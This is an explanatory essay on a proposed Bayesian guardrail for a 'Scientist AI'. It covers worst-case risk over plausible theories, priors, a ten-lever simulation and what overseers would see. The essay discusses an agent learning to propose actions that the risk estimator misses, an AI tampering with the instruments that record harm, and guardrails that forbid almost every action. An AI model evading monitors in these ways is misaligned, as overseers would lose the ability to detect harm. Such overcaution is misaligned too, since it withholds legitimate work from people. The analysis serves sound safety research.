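Suppose each rate law in the invented example had a prior of one third. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.0167. An overseer could choose 0.016, which drops the exponential law and gives a bound of 0.02. For a 99% guarantee, α must be below 0.0033, which keeps the exponential law and raises the bound to 0.5. A plant that accepts risks of up to 5% would therefore permit the heating with a 95% guarantee but refuse it with a 99% guarantee.

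The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. It also assumes that the program has the exact posteriors and that every theory gives a probability of harm, which requires a definition of harm. The guarantee does not require the observations to be independent.

If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, a simpler rule works. It multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability and uses the harm probability of the theory with the largest product. The products here are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.005, so the estimate is again 0.5, from the exponential law. With enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true harm probability, but the theorem does not give the amount needed.

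### When the true theory is missing or ranks low

If the true theory is not on the list, no choice of α can protect an overseer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample in which a coin is fair, but the program considers only coins that land heads 60% or 40% of the time. The posterior never settles, and keeps shifting nearly all the probability from one wrong theory to the other.

The 2026 safety case also assumes that its class of models contains a correct one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defend this assumption by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which can express every known scientific model. But a system that can express a theory may still fail to find it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search to a visually impaired person using an altimeter to look for every mountain in the world. It suggests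 giving the system all the theories that human scientists have proposed. That would prevent some omissions, but it would not supply theories that nobody has conceived.

A true theory can also be on the list but fall below the cutoff. The formula that generated the simulated galaxies was 6.3 nats behind the leader, so a cutoff factor of 100, for example, would have excluded it. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires a smaller α when the true theory has a smaller prior, as long formulas do.

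α may have to be very small. The form of the Friedmann equation, for example, takes 12.48 nats to encode, which corresponds to a prior of roughly 1 in 260,000. A 95% guarantee would then require an α below about 1 in 5 million, or a tolerance of about 15 nats. On the chronometer data the equation was only 7.1 nats behind, so the guarantee requires a tolerance about twice as wide as this case needed. An overseer does not know which theory is true and has to guess how small its prior might be.

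The prior may be wrong. Suppose the exponential rate law's posterior is low partly because of a 3-nat penalty on its form, and a chemist sees no physical reason for the penalty. Without the penalty, the law's posterior rises from 0.01 to 0.17 and the average harm estimate from 0.0077 to 0.087. The worst case within a factor of 20 rises from 0.02 to 0.5, while the worst case within a factor of 100 stays at 0.5. Using a wide tolerance therefore gives some protection against a bad prior, while averaging does not.

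Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want a broad, neutral prior and suggest basing it on description length. But two defensible priors can rank the same theory very differently, as they did with the inflation potentials. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that the choice of language for describing theories, which determines their length, is an important question.

### A rule that forbids everything

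Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the cautious rule in a simulated game with ten levers. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determine each lever's average reward, so there are 1,024 possible settings. The player benefits from high rewards, but any reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. A game lasts at most 25 moves, and the researchers simulated 10,000 games for each version of the guardrail.

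With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every move, so the player rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few moves and the player often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averages over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the worst case to the average.

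It also shows that a limit on the risk of each action can be too weak. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% risk per move. Taking a 10% risk of an explosion 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Overcaution gets worse with richer theories. Anyone can add to a good theory a clause that predicts disaster from one untried action, and the new theory will fit the past data exactly as well as the old one. If the clause takes ten bits, the new theory's prior is 1,024 times lower. A tolerance factor of 100 would exclude it, but the factor of 5 million that the Friedmann equation required would admit it. A set wide enough to guarantee that it contains a moderately long true law may therefore also contain, for almost any new action, a theory that predicts disaster.

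Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, as evidence against theories that predict harm from it. This helps with familiar actions, but not with actions too dangerous to demonstrate.

Another reply is to treat a refusal as a reason to gather more evidence. If the plant accepts risks of up to 5%, only the exponential law rules out heating the reactor. A small test in a laboratory vessel might add 5 nats of evidence against that law, raising the odds against it from 90 to 1 to about 13,000 to 1. The worst case within a factor of 100 would then fall to 0.02, and the plant could heat the reactor. The average of 0.0077 could not have prompted this test, because it does not show which theory the risk comes from.

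### What would the overseer read?

No overseer can read thousands of theories, but a program could compute the worst case among them and display only the leading theory and the one that produces the worst case. In the design by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, a component called the Explainer proposes a few statements that bear on a question, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. The system can return these statements with its answer as a trace of its reasoning.

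The theory that sets the limit is hard to find. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that approximating the set of theories the rule keeps is much harder than approximating the posterior. Random draws from the posterior seldom include improbable theories, so a program would have to search deliberately for alarming ones. One suggestion is to look for partial theories, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong. An agent could also learn to propose actions whose danger the risk estimator fails to detect.

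The guardrail in the 2026 safety case withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. The prediction approximates the posterior, so it averages over theories instead of taking the worst case. If the chance of harm is 0.001 without the heating and 0.0077 with it, the log-odds rise by about 2 nats. An overseer who saw only this figure could not tell whether every theory gave a small risk or one gave a large risk. The guardrail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is closer to the cautious rule, because it can block an action that is harmful under even one plausible reading of a safety instruction.

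A reasoning trace can also leave things out. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. He accepts that the design does not fully solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned internally.

### The case for one explicit theory

A sceptic can reply that most of the benefit comes from having an explicit theory at all. An engineer who receives a rate law can insert the new temperature, check the law's units and limits, and compare it with known chemistry. A neural network that outputs "0.001" allows none of these checks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a theory made of simple causal mechanisms is much easier to interpret than one large network. That argument supports explicit theories whether the AI reports one or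 many.

Explicit theories may also help less than they appear to. LawZero describes the Scientist AI's predictions as transparent, auditable and verifiable, but according to the 2025 paper, people could not easily interpret some of them in full. Exact averaging is usually impossible, so a neural network would turn the theories into answers. An engineer can average the predictions of three rate laws by hand, but with a theory of an economy, the overseer would have to trust the network that works out its consequences.

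The sceptic is right when every plausible theory leads to the same decision. If the risk were below 0.2% under all three rate laws, the overseer would lose nothing by reading only the linear one, although somebody would first have to check the other two.

A set adds most when its theories make the same predictions for all the data but different predictions for the proposed action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the instruments record harm. The two make identical predictions while the instruments work, so no amount of data collected then changes the odds between them. Their predictions differ for an action that disables the instruments. An overseer who received only the second theory could check it against every past record and find no errors. If α is small enough, the cautious rule is very likely to keep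 both theories. It could then block the first attempt at tampering, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

An overseer could get much of this benefit from a short report that gives the recommended theory and the most probable theory that would reverse the decision. For the reactor, with a limit of 1%, these would be the linear law and the quadratic law, at odds of 10 to 1. The exponential law is more alarming, but the quadratic law is harder to dismiss and is enough to rule out the heating. Such a report would need testing with real overseers, because the dissenting model in the hotel-review experiment did not make people more accurate overall.

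### What exists so far

The existing programs work at a much smaller scale than the proposal calls for. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that researchers had tried its inference methods only on short theories in particular domains, using neural networks much smaller than those in leading AI systems. The test of the cautious rule covered only 1,024 settings, each with a simple formula for the payouts.

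For equations, the nearest thing to the proposed world model is ERRLESS, which Bengio co-authored and which trains a neural network to draw formulas in proportion to their posterior probability. On the benchmark of physics formulas, Boussif and colleagues limited it to formulas with at most 32 nodes and three constants. On 12 difficult real datasets, it scored 0.350 for prediction accuracy, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.625 for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It also has to train again for every new dataset, whereas the Scientist AI is supposed to answer questions about anything.

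The larger system exists mainly as a specification. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they give no finished algorithm for it. They also say that some of their assumptions about language and learning still need testing. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the team has proposed experiments to test them. In the short term, the 2025 plan is to adapt existing language models as guardrails, which would be quicker but lack the stronger guarantees.

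Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper. Rob Wiblin, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, reports that they also think the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio says in the interview that the same mathematics can turn the predictor into an agent with similar guarantees, but the July safety case does not cover such agents. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as one layer of protection, to be combined with safeguards for the whole system around it.

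Researchers could test the cautious rule on equations now. They could simulate a dataset from a known law and use ESR to list every short formula for it. They could then define harm as a prediction above some limit, apply the rule at several tolerances, and count how often it blocks a safe action or permits a dangerous one.
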